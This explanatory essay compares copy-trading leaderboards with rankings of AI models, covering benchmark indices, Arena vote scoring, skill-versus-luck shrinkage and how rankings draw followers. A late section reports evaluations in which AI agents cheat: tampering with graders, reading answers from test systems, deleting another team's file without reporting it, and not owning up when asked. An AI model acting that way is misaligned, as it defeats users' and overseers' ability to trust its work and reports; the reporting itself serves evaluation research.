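# What copy trading shows about relying on top-ranked AI advisors

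## How ranked advisors work in copy trading and in AI

Copy trading services automatically repeat one person's trades in another person's account. The person who makes the trades is the leader, and the person who copies them is the follower. Followers usually find a leader on a leaderboard, a public list that the platform orders by a score such as profit over the past year. People who want help from an AI model can now consult similar leaderboards, which rank hundreds of models by test results or users' votes. People also give AI models a growing share of their coding, writing and research. In both settings, people rely on an advisor, whether a trader, a fund or an AI model, that they found through a ranking.

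Copy-trading platforms record every trade, so researchers have been able to track what happens after people start copying top-ranked traders. Followers concentrate on the same few traders, take more risk than they otherwise would, and often earn less than the record that attracted them. It is unclear which of these harms people should expect from AI advisors and which are specific to financial markets, because nearly all the direct measurements are financial. How much a claim about AI can be trusted depends on whether it rests on a measurement of AI users, an inference from a mechanism that both settings share, or conjecture.

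### From leaderboard to trade

*Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, includes an account by Australia's regulator of how copy trading works. The platform gives each leader a profile showing their open and recently closed trades, profit and loss, leaderboard position and number of current copiers. The follower picks a leader, decides how much money to commit, and chooses whether to copy the leader's existing positions or only new ones. Software then places the trades in real time, without the follower needing to know about any particular trade.

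Followers copy a leader's trades in proportion to the money they have committed. If a leader puts 10% of a 50,000-dollar account into an asset, a follower who has committed 10,000 dollars automatically buys 1,000 dollars' worth. If the asset then falls by 30%, each loses 3% of their account, which is 1,500 dollars for the leader and 300 for the follower. That loss may still matter more to the follower, because the 10,000 dollars may be most of their savings while the leader's account may be a small part of their wealth. Copy trading also tends to involve short-term bets on currencies, crypto-assets and other volatile products, often with borrowed money, and IOSCO warns that this borrowing can cause people to lose more than they put in.

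Almost anyone can become a leader. Platforms may require less knowledge of leaders than of their own staff, according to IOSCO, and followers may take a leader's presence on the platform as an endorsement. Japan is an exception because its law requires leaders to register if they are paid for investment advice. The Japanese regulator thinks this is probably why copy trading is rare there. The one Japanese company that offers the service does not pay its leaders.

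Elsewhere, pay is central. In *Trading on Social Trading Platforms*, Tong and Preda describe platforms that rank traders by performance metrics, build in automatic copying, and give successful leaders a share of their followers' profits. Suppose the share is 10% and followers have committed a million dollars. If the account gains 20% in a year, the leader earns 20,000 dollars from the followers' profits. If it loses 20%, the followers lose 200,000 dollars, while the leader misses the fee and loses only on their own money in the account. A leader with a small account and a large following therefore has some reason to gamble.

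Other platforms pay leaders by the volume their followers trade, which rewards frequent trading whether or not it makes money. The platform also earns from trading, through commissions or the gap between its buying and selling prices, so it benefits from leaders who attract money and trade a lot. It also chooses the metric that sorts the list followers see first. Sorting by last year's return puts different people on the front page than sorting by smallest loss, and few newcomers will scroll through thousands of names to see the rest.

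### Benchmark indices

AI models reach the top of a public list by three main routes. The simplest is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score every model. An index averages several benchmarks into one number. The most prominent index in late 2026 comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) calls it "closely-watched" and reports that Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" on X when Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overtook all of Google's models on the index in September.

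The current version combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one of the most heavily weighted components, at 15%, models produce finished documents for 91 tasks from simulated business projects, which include spreadsheets, interview transcripts and exported chat messages. Other AI models do much of the marking. For each check, the testers draw one judge from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so that no company's judge marks all the work by that company's models. Another component has 3,000 factual questions and gives separate credit for right answers and for not making things up.

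Any such average depends on a choice of weights that the final number doesn't show. If coding and science are weighted equally, a model that gains 20 points in coding and loses 20 in science keeps the same index, though a programmer and a chemist would disagree about whether it had improved. A ranking's validity is how closely the quality it ranks matches what a given user needs, so one number cannot be equally valid for everybody. Artificial Analysis concedes that the index "may not apply directly to every use case" but maintains that it is a more useful synthesis than any other existing metric.

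The tests also have to be replaced as models improve. For version 4.0, the company replaced three widely used benchmarks that the best models had largely mastered, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led that version with 51 points. The leader on version 5.0.1 has 65, but the two scores come from different sets of tests, so they can't be meaningfully compared.

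### Voting arenas

An arena uses head-to-head contests instead of an exam. The best known, now called Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley as Chatbot Arena. A user submits a question, two randomly selected anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer (Willison, 2025). Arena (2026) reports that its main chat leaderboard, Text Arena, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026.

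To turn votes into scores, Arena uses a scale that works like chess ratings. If model A's score exceeds model B's by d points, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The odds of winning are 10^(d/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%. A statistical procedure called the Bradley–Terry fit looks for the set of scores whose predictions best match all the recorded votes. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change them.

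The same procedure can correct for some voter biases. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from contests that it inserts into ordinary chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias so that these preferences no longer raise a model's score.

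The formula makes the top models look closely matched. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Text Arena in late November with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon in second place, which corresponds to winning 51% of votes. Against the model in fifteenth place, with 1,493 points, the leader should win about 55%. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena recommends as "solid performance at 1/100th the price", should beat the leader in more than a third of contests. But a vote does not record how much better the winning answer was. An answer that wins because it is slightly better worded counts the same as one that wins because it avoids a ruinous error, so a small lead in votes could still hide a difference that matters a lot to someone.

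Some gaps are too small to establish an order. In the first week of September, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart of AI models from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 (±4). The site tells readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties, and adds that the votes reflect subjective preference and are not an absolute test of ability.

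### Live contests with measured outcomes

Live contests score advisors by the results of their actions. Copy-trading leaderboards fall into this category because they rank traders by profit rather than by votes. The closest AI equivalents are contests in which models trade real money, and outsiders have been able to copy the models' trades in some of them.

Outcomes are harder to see in everyday work. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It tracks whether users in real sessions download the resulting file, express disapproval, try again, or have to correct the agent. From these signals Arena estimates each model's "net improvement", the difference that choosing the model makes to how a session goes. The signals measure results more directly than a vote on two chat answers, but less directly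 than profit and loss, because a user can download a file without noticing a mistake in it.

The choice of signal can also change the ranking even when the models stay the same. Until the end of September, Agent Arena's score for steerability (how well a model responds to correction) counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. This gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass, and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena then changed the score to count every turn it could judge. Twelve days later, it redefined another signal, for command-line use, and told users that many models had shifted as a result.

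### Who leads, and who pays for the rankings

The main lists had different models in first place in late November 2026. The table combines the standings from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Text Arena, and Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which draws on about a million agent sessions.

| Leaderboard | What produces the score | First place | Place of Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nine benchmarks | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | First, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
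| Text Arena | Votes on pairs of chat answers | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Eighth |
| Arena Coding Index | Signals from live coding sessions | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | First, by 107 points |

Someone who asks for "the top model" will therefore get a different advisor depending on the list. The top model also changes often. Gemini 4 Carbon led an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis table. Claude Fable 5 led Text Arena in early September. Eleven weeks later its score was almost unchanged, at 1,504 points, but it had dropped to sixth because newer models had scored higher. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own aggregate index, found that GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no model since has led for much more than three months.

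The money behind these lists comes partly from investors and partly from the companies on them. Arena announced a funding round of 150 million dollars, led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office, and it also sells evaluations. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, infers from the pattern of Arena's early revenue that most of it came from leading AI laboratories and large enterprises, and reports that customers pay according to how much testing they run. The inference is unaudited, but if it is right, the companies behind the ranked advisors are among Arena's best customers. Some of these companies have also used Arena to test unreleased models in private. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng is an investor in Artificial Analysis, as the DeepLearning.AI article disclosed.

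The two kinds of advisor differ more in how they earn money. An AI developer takes no cut of a user's gains. It charges a subscription or a price per unit of text. According to the price list that IT之家 printed, for example, Claude Fable 5 costs 10 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and 50 dollars per million that it writes. The developer is therefore more like a leader who earns from volume than one who earns from profit. It should have little incentive to gamble with users' money in the hope of a large fee, but it still has an incentive to encourage more use. This is an inference from the pay schemes, and flat subscriptions weaken the latter incentive, since extra use then costs the developer money.

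### Choosing an advisor and deferring to one

Relying on a ranked advisor involves two easily confused acts. Choosing means picking an advisor, often using a leaderboard. A person does this once or occasionally, based on an average over other people's tasks. Deferral means acting on the advisor's decision without checking it, and it happens again with every trade or answer.

In ordinary copy trading, one click both chooses a leader and defers to that leader's trades, but financial regulators have had to separate the two steps. IOSCO notes that platforms in Israel offer a fully automatic service and a semi-automatic one, in which the follower receives a notice of each trade and decides whether to make it. The two services can have the same leader and leaderboard and differ only in how the follower defers. Under European law, if trades go through with no further action by the client, the firm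 is managing a portfolio and needs authorisation to do so. If the client must act each time, the service may count as investment advice or as simply passing on orders.

People using AI are more likely than copy traders to choose an advisor by its rank without deferring to it, or to defer to one they didn't choose. A programmer may pick the top model on a coding leaderboard but read every line it writes. An office worker may use whatever assistant the employer installed and paste its answers into documents unread. If the programmer ends up with poor software, a misleading ranking may be to blame, and a better one might help. A better ranking would help the office worker much less, because that person needs a reason to check the answers. AI agents push users towards something like automatic copy trading, because a person who leaves an agent running for hours cannot sensibly approve each step.

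Text Arena scores are more useful to someone who checks a model's answers than to someone who defers to the model. Voters see both answers and presumably read them before choosing, so the scores reflect how models do under inspection. Someone who defers has stopped inspecting, and needs to know how often the model goes wrong in ways that a reader would miss or never see. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index that tracks roughly this sort of failure in agent sessions, including unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

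## Why first place overstates how good the winner is

The advisor at the top of a leaderboard has usually been both good and lucky. Even if the skill lasts, the luck won't, so a follower who joins after the ranking comes out should expect worse results than the leader's record shows. This is true even if the leader is honest and keeps trading exactly as before.

### Skill, luck and the top score

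Suppose an advisor's score for the year has two parts:

score = skill + luck

Skill stays the same from year to year. Luck changes every year, averages zero, and is unrelated to skill. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the skill to expect from an advisor with a known score is

expected skill = average + reliability × (score − average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between advisors:

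reliability = var(skill) / (var(skill) + var(luck))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely values spread around their average. The formula comes from linear prediction, where the best straight-line forecast of skill from score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. Because luck is unrelated to skill, the covariance is var(skill) and the variance of the score is var(skill) + var(luck). If reliability is 1, followers can treat scores as exact measures of skill. The winner's expected skill is the same as everyone else's when reliability is 0.

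In a hypothetical group of 100 advisors, scores average 0, skill has a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and luck has an SD of 2. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill, is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and scores have an SD of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 SDs above the mean, so the top score averages about 5.6. The winner's expected skill is a fifth of that, about 1.1, and the other 4.5 points are luck. The winner's expected score next year is therefore also about 1.1, which is 80% lower even though the advisor's skill hasn't changed.

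The winner is still a better choice than a random name from the list. A skill of 1.1 is higher than that of about 87% of the field, and the winner has about an 11% chance of being worse than average. But the most skilled of the 100 has a skill of about 2.5, and that person is probably further down the list.

Longer lists make the overstatement larger. With 10,000 advisors, the top score averages about 8.6 and the winner's skill about 1.7, so the overstatement grows from 4.5 to 6.9. A platform that signs up more leaders will show a higher top score on its front page, even if the new leaders are no better than the old ones.

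A longer record makes a score more reliable because luck averages out. Averaging over k years divides the variance of luck by k. In the example, four years of results raise reliability from 0.2 to 0.5, and sixteen years raise it to 0.8. Sorting leaders by last month's profit lowers reliability, because a month is a shorter record than a year.

### When the best record is a warning

The formula assumes that luck plays an equally large part in everyone's results, but on a copy-trading platform, one leader may hold a diversified account while another bets borrowed money on a single currency. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability*, argued that when luck matters more for some people than for others, the very best results can come mostly from the people whose results depend most on chance. Someone with a merely good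 record may be the better choice.

Suppose half the advisors are steady traders with a luck SD of 0.5, half are gamblers with a luck SD of 3, and skill has an SD of 1 in both groups. A score of 2 could easily come from either group, and the expected skill behind it is about 0.78. A score of 5 almost certainly comes from a gambler, because a steady trader would have to score more than four SDs above average to reach it. Reliability among gamblers is only 0.1, so the expected skill behind a score of 5 is about 0.5. In a field of 100, the top score would average about 7.1, which would indicate a skill of about 0.71, still less than the skill expected from a score of 2.

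Stricter filtering can select less skilled leaders for a related reason. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens modelled performers who are repeatedly selected on results that combine skill and noise. The average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. A follower who considers only the top 1% of leaders could therefore do worse than one who considers the top 10%. Both results are theoretical, and how often they apply depends on how much leaders differ in the risks they take.

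### How long investment winners keep winning

Mutual funds, which pool investors' money under professional managers, provide the longest records for testing the model. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, Carhart (1997) followed 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993. He included the third or so that had closed by then, because leaving out failures would have made past winners look better than they were. Every January he sorted the funds into ten groups by the previous year's return and tracked each group for a year.

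The top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 24 percentage points in the year used for sorting and by 8 points in the following year. If skill were fixed and luck independent from year to year, the reliability of a one-year return would be about a third.

Even a third is probably too much credit for the managers. Shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for a while, an effect called momentum, and Carhart found that last year's winning funds mostly happened to hold such shares. Momentum and the types of company held accounted for 4.6 of the 8 points, and differences in fees and trading costs for another 1.7. Most of the rest came from the unusually bad results of the bottom tenth. Carhart could explain all but 0.1 points of the 5.4-point gap between the top tenth and the second-worst tenth. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it the next year, compared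 with the 90% expected by chance.

Carhart was responding to *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds* (Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1993), which found that good performance persisted, most strongly over about four quarters. Both studies found some persistence over a year but disagreed about its cause. That persistence may since have disappeared. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* (Choi and Zhao, 2021) reproduced Carhart's results for the period he studied but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018.

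The newest figures are mixed. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, counts how many top funds stay at the top in every following year. The table compares some of its results with what we would expect if each year's ranking were random.

| Starting group | Stayed there through 2025 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Large-company funds, top quarter in 2023 | 28.9% | 6.25% |
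| Large-company funds, top half in 2023 | 49.4% | 25% |
| Large-company funds, top quarter in 2021 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Large-company funds, top half in 2021 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| Small-company funds, top quarter in 2021 | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 164 funds started in that group and we would expect fewer than one to remain by chance. The first two rows are also far above chance, which is hard to reconcile with the scorecard's general conclusion that outperformance tends to be luck.

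Among large-company funds in the top quarter over 2020–2022, only 6% were in the top quarter again over 2023–2025, while 49% of those in the bottom quarter moved to the top quarter. If results in the two periods were independent luck, about a quarter of each group would have finished there. A reversal this large suggests that many funds shared a bet, such as a preference for cheap or fast-growing companies, which paid off in one period and lost in the next. Choi and Zhao likewise attribute part of the lost persistence to weaker returns on the styles that past winners favoured. Shared bets can keep the same funds at the top for two or three years and make a ranking look more reliable than it is.

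In some fund categories, past rank does help predict later rank. In the American scorecard, 47% of the high-yield bond funds in the top quarter over 2016–2020 stayed there over the next five years, though that group had only 38 funds. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* also reports that five of seven categories had more three-year repeat winners than chance would produce. Poor performance is even more persistent. Among American share funds, 23% of those in the bottom quarter closed or merged within five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. Rankings may therefore be more useful for ruling out low-ranked advisors than for choosing the best one.

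Reliability is probably lower on copy-trading leaderboards than among mutual funds, because leaders can have much shorter records, hold fewer assets and borrow more, all of which increase the share of luck in a score. This is an inference from the model, since these studies covered only funds.

### Why luck matters less in AI scores

An arena score rests on far more evidence than a year of trading does. Text Arena has 9.2 million votes across 427 models, and each vote compares two models, so the average model has taken part in about 43,000 contests. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate equals about seven points on Arena's scale, and the typical error in a score after n votes is about 347/√n points. For 43,000 votes, that is 1.7 points, or a 95% margin of about ±3. IT之家 reported similar margins in September, ±5 and ±4 for the top two models.

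The same shrinkage formula then lowers the winner's score only slightly. The top fifteen models on Text Arena spanned 34 points in late November. If their scores were evenly spaced, the SD would be about 10.5, while a margin of ±5 corresponds to a luck SD of about 2.5. Reliability within that group would be about 0.94, compared with 0.2 in the worked example and at most a third in Carhart's data. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, scored about 17 points above the middle of the group, and its true score should be about 16 points above it. Reliability should be even closer to 1 over the whole list, where models differ much more.

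The best reason to doubt that lessons from copy trading apply to AI is that an AI model's skill can be measured more reliably than a fund's. A fund's return last year is a single result, heavily affected by luck, and nobody can rerun the year. Testers can put thousands of questions to an AI model, and the differences between strong and weak models are large. The figure of 0.94 is inferred from published scores and accounts only for luck in the voting, but it would have to be badly wrong to be close to the figure for funds.

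AI models also lose first place differently from funds. Claude Fable 5 kept almost the same score on Text Arena while newer models overtook it. Someone who chose it in September still had nearly the same advisor in November, whereas someone who buys last year's best fund often finds that it no longer performs as well. This comparison makes Arena scores look a little more stable than they are, because the November score probably included many of the September votes.

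Scores for new models are less reliable because they are based on fewer votes. A model with 500 votes has a margin of error of about ±30 points, nearly the whole distance between first and fifteenth place. As with the gambler in the earlier example, an extreme score for such a model is more likely to be luck than one for a model with tens of thousands of votes.

Benchmarks can have the same weakness, since many contain few tasks. One of the most heavily weighted components of the Artificial Analysis index has 91 tasks. If each were scored pass or fail, the choice of tasks alone would typically shift the score of a model that passed half of them by about five percentage points. Giving every model the same tasks reduces the error when comparing models, and averaging nine benchmarks reduces it further, so the index should be steadier than any one component.

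### Close contests at the top

A ranking can be reliable overall and still put neighbouring models in the wrong order. In September, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by two points, but there was about a 27% chance that the true order was the reverse, given the published margins and assuming independent errors. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points. If both had margins of ±5, that lead was about 97% likely to be real, but it meant only one extra win in a hundred votes, which hardly matters to a user.

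*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes would have to be deleted to change the leader. Checking every possible subset would take too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. In a historical set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, deleting two votes swapped first and second place, both held by preview versions of GPT-4. In each deleted vote, one of these two models had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

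Huang and colleagues searched for the worst case, and deleting two of the 57,477 votes at random would almost never change the leader. When they ran the same test on basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team, yet few people would conclude that basketball results are meaningless. Teams and models can be so close that a handful of results decides the order. In the AI case, the two leaders were versions of the same product, and a user who chose the wrong one would have lost very little.

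Accounting for margins of error does not always make first place secure. Arena also publishes ranks that do this, so models too close to separate can share a place. Huang and colleagues found cases in which one model ranked first alone even under this method, but lost its sole lead when they deleted a small fraction of the votes.

One other ranking was much harder to change. On MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert judgements, or 2.7%, to change the leader. They suggest that careful questions and expert judges made the ranking more stable. Another possible explanation is that MT-bench compared only six models, and a short list is likely to have wider gaps between neighbours. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

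### Good scores for somebody else's task

Everything so far concerns whether a model would get the same score again. A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing for a particular user, which is the problem of validity. Let r be the correlation between the ranked score and how well models meet that user's own needs. For a model whose score is z SDs above average,

expected value to the user = r × z

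in SDs above the average model. If r is 0.5, a model 2 SDs above average on the leaderboard should be only 1 SD above average for that user. The reasoning is the same as for luck, with one important difference. Collecting more votes makes luck smaller, but it does nothing to a mismatch between the voters' needs and the user's.

A high correlation across the whole leaderboard can also mislead, because nearly everyone chooses from the top few of the 427 models, where scores are close together. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 over the full list, and scores there have an SD of 100 points, ten times that of the top fifteen. If the relationship is otherwise the same throughout, the correlation within the top fifteen is only about 0.2. The leaderboard would be excellent for ruling out bad models but nearly useless for choosing between good ones. The SD of 100 is an assumption, but any large difference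 between the two spreads has a similar effect.

The same models rank differently near the top depending on the kind of work. Someone who used Text Arena's chat ranking to choose a coding agent in late November would have passed over Claude Fable 5.2, the clear leader of Arena's coding index.

Cheating is a sharper test because it matters most to people who don't check an agent's work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file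 that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 such scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, second on the Artificial Analysis index, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2, first on that index, tied for fifth at 4.1%. The Gemini 4 models, one of which leads Text Arena, cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

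The two orders partly agree. The two most capable models are both among the six that cheated least, so a person who picked from the top of the capability index would have avoided the models that cheated most. But the first model cheated about five times as much as the second in these tests. A user might accept that for a more capable model if they read every line of its work, but perhaps not if they leave it to work alone.

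Luck affects this ranking too. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain. The leader's true rate is probably somewhat higher than 0.8%, because the lowest of 20 noisy results tends to be lucky. The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is much too large to be luck. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself.

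More capable models do not necessarily cheat less. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking exercises in which they searched for hidden text, and counted any step outside the permitted limits as cheating. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences that small could easily be chance, so these three successive models show no clear trend. The institute attributes much of the behaviour to how developers train a model and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check, because when the institute's researchers did so, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong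 less than half the time.

Even a score for cheating depends on the kinds of cheating it covers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents opportunities to skip a verification step, infer an answer from stray information about the task, or alter the functions that grade them. A model could resist these and still break out of a hacking exercise. Gray Swan's rankings also change with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

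Cheating can also distort capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined all 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In many of the other passes, the model had found a published solution online or read the answer from the test system. Cheating also affected the ranking because it helped some models more than others, with some scores up to five times too high. A buyer could therefore have paid for a model that ranked well because it was good at finding existing answers, then used it for a job that had none. Developers need not have intended this, and deliberate inflation of scores is a further problem.

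The studies of cheating measure particular gaps between a score and what some users need. They don't give r for an ordinary office, laboratory or household, and it will differ between them. Users who can recognise good work can also try several models on their own tasks. This trial measures the right thing, but luck has a large effect on the result. Its correlation with the quality the user wants is the square root of its reliability, so it is a better guide than the leaderboard whenever its reliability is greater than r².

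Suppose the models on a shortlist succeed on 80% of a user's tasks on average, and their true success rates have an SD of five points. If the user tries each model on 20 tasks, luck adds variation with an SD of about nine points. The trial's reliability is only 0.24, but its scores have a correlation of about 0.49 with what the user wants, well above the 0.2 in the example of the top fifteen. Twenty relevant tasks would be a better guide to the shortlist than millions of strangers' votes.

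Rare failures are easier to miss. If a model cheats in 4.1% of runs, a user who watches 20 runs has about a 43% chance of seeing no cheating. For that kind of risk, people have to depend on larger tests run by someone else.

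## How a place on the leaderboard attracts followers

A misleading ranking can only hurt people who act on it. Followers on copy-trading platforms act on rankings, and a leader's rank seems to influence them more than the leader's return. There is much less evidence about AI. Developers often choose a cheaper or more familiar model over the highest-scoring one, and no published study appears to have measured how much rank alone increases a model's use.

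### Two platforms with different default orders

Kawai, Soska and colleagues tracked leaders on two cryptocurrency copy-trading platforms, TraderWagon and Bybit, from October 2022 to August 2023. They presented the results in *Stranger Danger?* at CHI 2024, a conference on human-computer interaction. People on these platforms typically commit $500 to $2,000 or more, so they may have good reason to look beyond the first list they see.

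By default, TraderWagon sorted that list by leaders' returns over the past 30 days, highest first, while Bybit sorted it by the total profit their followers had made. On each platform, leaders who ranked higher on the default measure tended to be more popular. On TraderWagon, the correlation between a leader's popularity and their rank by 30-day return was −0.53 to −0.57 (negative because the best rank is the lowest number). On Bybit, the correlation was −0.65 for rank by followers' total profit, but only −0.25 for rank by 30-day return. Squaring these figures suggests that rank by 30-day return accounts for about 30% of the variation in popularity on TraderWagon and about 6% on Bybit.

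The lists probably influenced people, who cared a lot about monthly returns on one platform and little on the other. But the platforms may also attract different people, and a comparison of two sites can't rule that out.

Bybit's −0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure partly counts followers:

total profit = number of followers × average profit per follower

When leaders are ranked by their followers' total profit, a leader with 1,000 followers who each made 10 dollars outranks one with 50 followers who each made 100. Popular leaders would therefore tend to rank highly even if nobody looked at the ranking. Among leaders whose followers made money, if follower numbers and profit per follower were unrelated and their logarithms varied equally, the correlation between the logarithms of follower numbers and total profit would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. That is stronger than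 the correlation on Bybit. The effect reverses among leaders whose followers lost money, since more followers mean a bigger total loss, so the way the ranking is calculated may not explain the whole correlation. But the Bybit correlation alone cannot show that the ranking attracted followers.

TraderWagon's measure doesn't include follower count, but people may simply want high returns and would look for them in any list. Kawai and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of a first-page place separately from the effect of return. One platform redesigned its pages during the study. A first-page place raised median popularity by 22 points on the researchers' scale before the redesign and by 13 afterwards. An extra 100% of return by itself added only 3 to 5 points. Taken literally, these estimates make a first-page place worth as much as an extra return of between 260% and 730%.

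But leaders reached the first page because of their records, not by random assignment, and they may also have been better known or promoted themselves more. A leader who runs several portfolios has several chances of getting there. Unless the estimate accounts for all such differences, it includes some of their effects as well as the page's.

The fall from 22 points to 13 is more informative, because a redesign changes what visitors see without changing anyone's skill. But the study covered a turbulent period for cryptocurrencies, including the collapse of the exchange FTX, and followers might have become more cautious even without the redesign. The study is good evidence that display matters, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

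### Fund lists and star ratings

Research on mutual funds comes closer to an experiment. The basic pattern has been familiar since Sirri and Tufano's *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998), which covered American share funds from 1971 to 1990. Investors put disproportionately more money into funds that had just done very well, but did not leave the worst funds at a comparable rate. Good performance attracted the most money at funds with high fees, and Sirri and Tufano took high fees as a sign of heavier marketing. Funds that received more media attention also had larger inflows. Their explanation was that searching through funds takes effort, so investors favour the ones that are easiest to find.

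These flows could still be a response to returns rather than to lists. Kaniel and Parham separated the two in *WSJ Category Kings*, published in 2017. The Wall Street Journal regularly printed the ten best-performing funds in each category. The tenth and eleventh funds may have almost the same return, but only the tenth appears in the paper. Funds that just made the list received about 31% more new money over the following quarter than funds that just missed it. Since the two groups had nearly the same records, the list itself probably caused most of the difference. A similar test on a copy-trading site would compare the last leader on page one with the first on page two.

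Star ratings have a similar effect. The research company Morningstar grades funds from one to five stars by their past risk-adjusted returns, and gives a fund its first rating after three years. In *Star Power*, published in 2008, Del Guercio and Tkac found that a first rating of five stars brought a fund an average of $26 million more than expected over six months, or 53% above its normal flow. Upgrades and downgrades also moved more money than the change in the fund's performance would predict.

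When Morningstar changed its formula in June 2002, it became possible to test whether investors were following the stars. The old formula compared each fund with share funds of all kinds, so when small companies did well, many small-company funds earned five stars together. The new one compared funds with others of the same style. Ben-David, Li and colleagues found, in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations*, that investors had been pouring money into whichever styles had recently done well. The new formula quickly weakened this pattern, even though the funds themselves had not changed overnight.

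Copy trading seems to have the same lopsided flows. *Social trading, communication, and networks* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites Röder and Walter's finding that money follows past performance on social trading platforms, but only among the top performers. The fund results make it more plausible that the first-page effect on TraderWagon and Bybit is real, though the copy-trading data alone can't prove it.

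### How popularity feeds on itself

Followers concentrate on very few leaders. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) is mainly a laboratory experiment on risk-taking, but it also includes public data collected from four platforms in May 2018. On eToro, only about 2,400 of 193,701 ranked users had any followers, and nearly 60% of those had exactly one. The most popular 5% of copied leaders, about 120 people or one in every 1,600 ranked users, accounted for 92.8% of all links between leaders and followers. Even on ZuluTrade, the least concentrated of the four platforms, the top 5%, about 23 people, had 61.1% of the links.

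Concentration doesn't prove that people follow rankings blindly, since everyone would sensibly pick the same leader if they could identify the best one. But one-year returns are a poor guide to skill, so these 120 people probably weren't so much better than everybody else. Followers may also attract more followers, since platforms show how many people already copy each leader.

A simple model shows why the first few followers matter far more than later ones. Suppose two equally skilled leaders start with one follower each, and every newcomer chooses between them with probabilities equal to their current shares of followers. Each leader's final share is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. One time in five, early luck alone gives one of them more than 90% of the followers. If both start with ten followers, each leader's final share stays between about 39% and 61% two times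 out of three.

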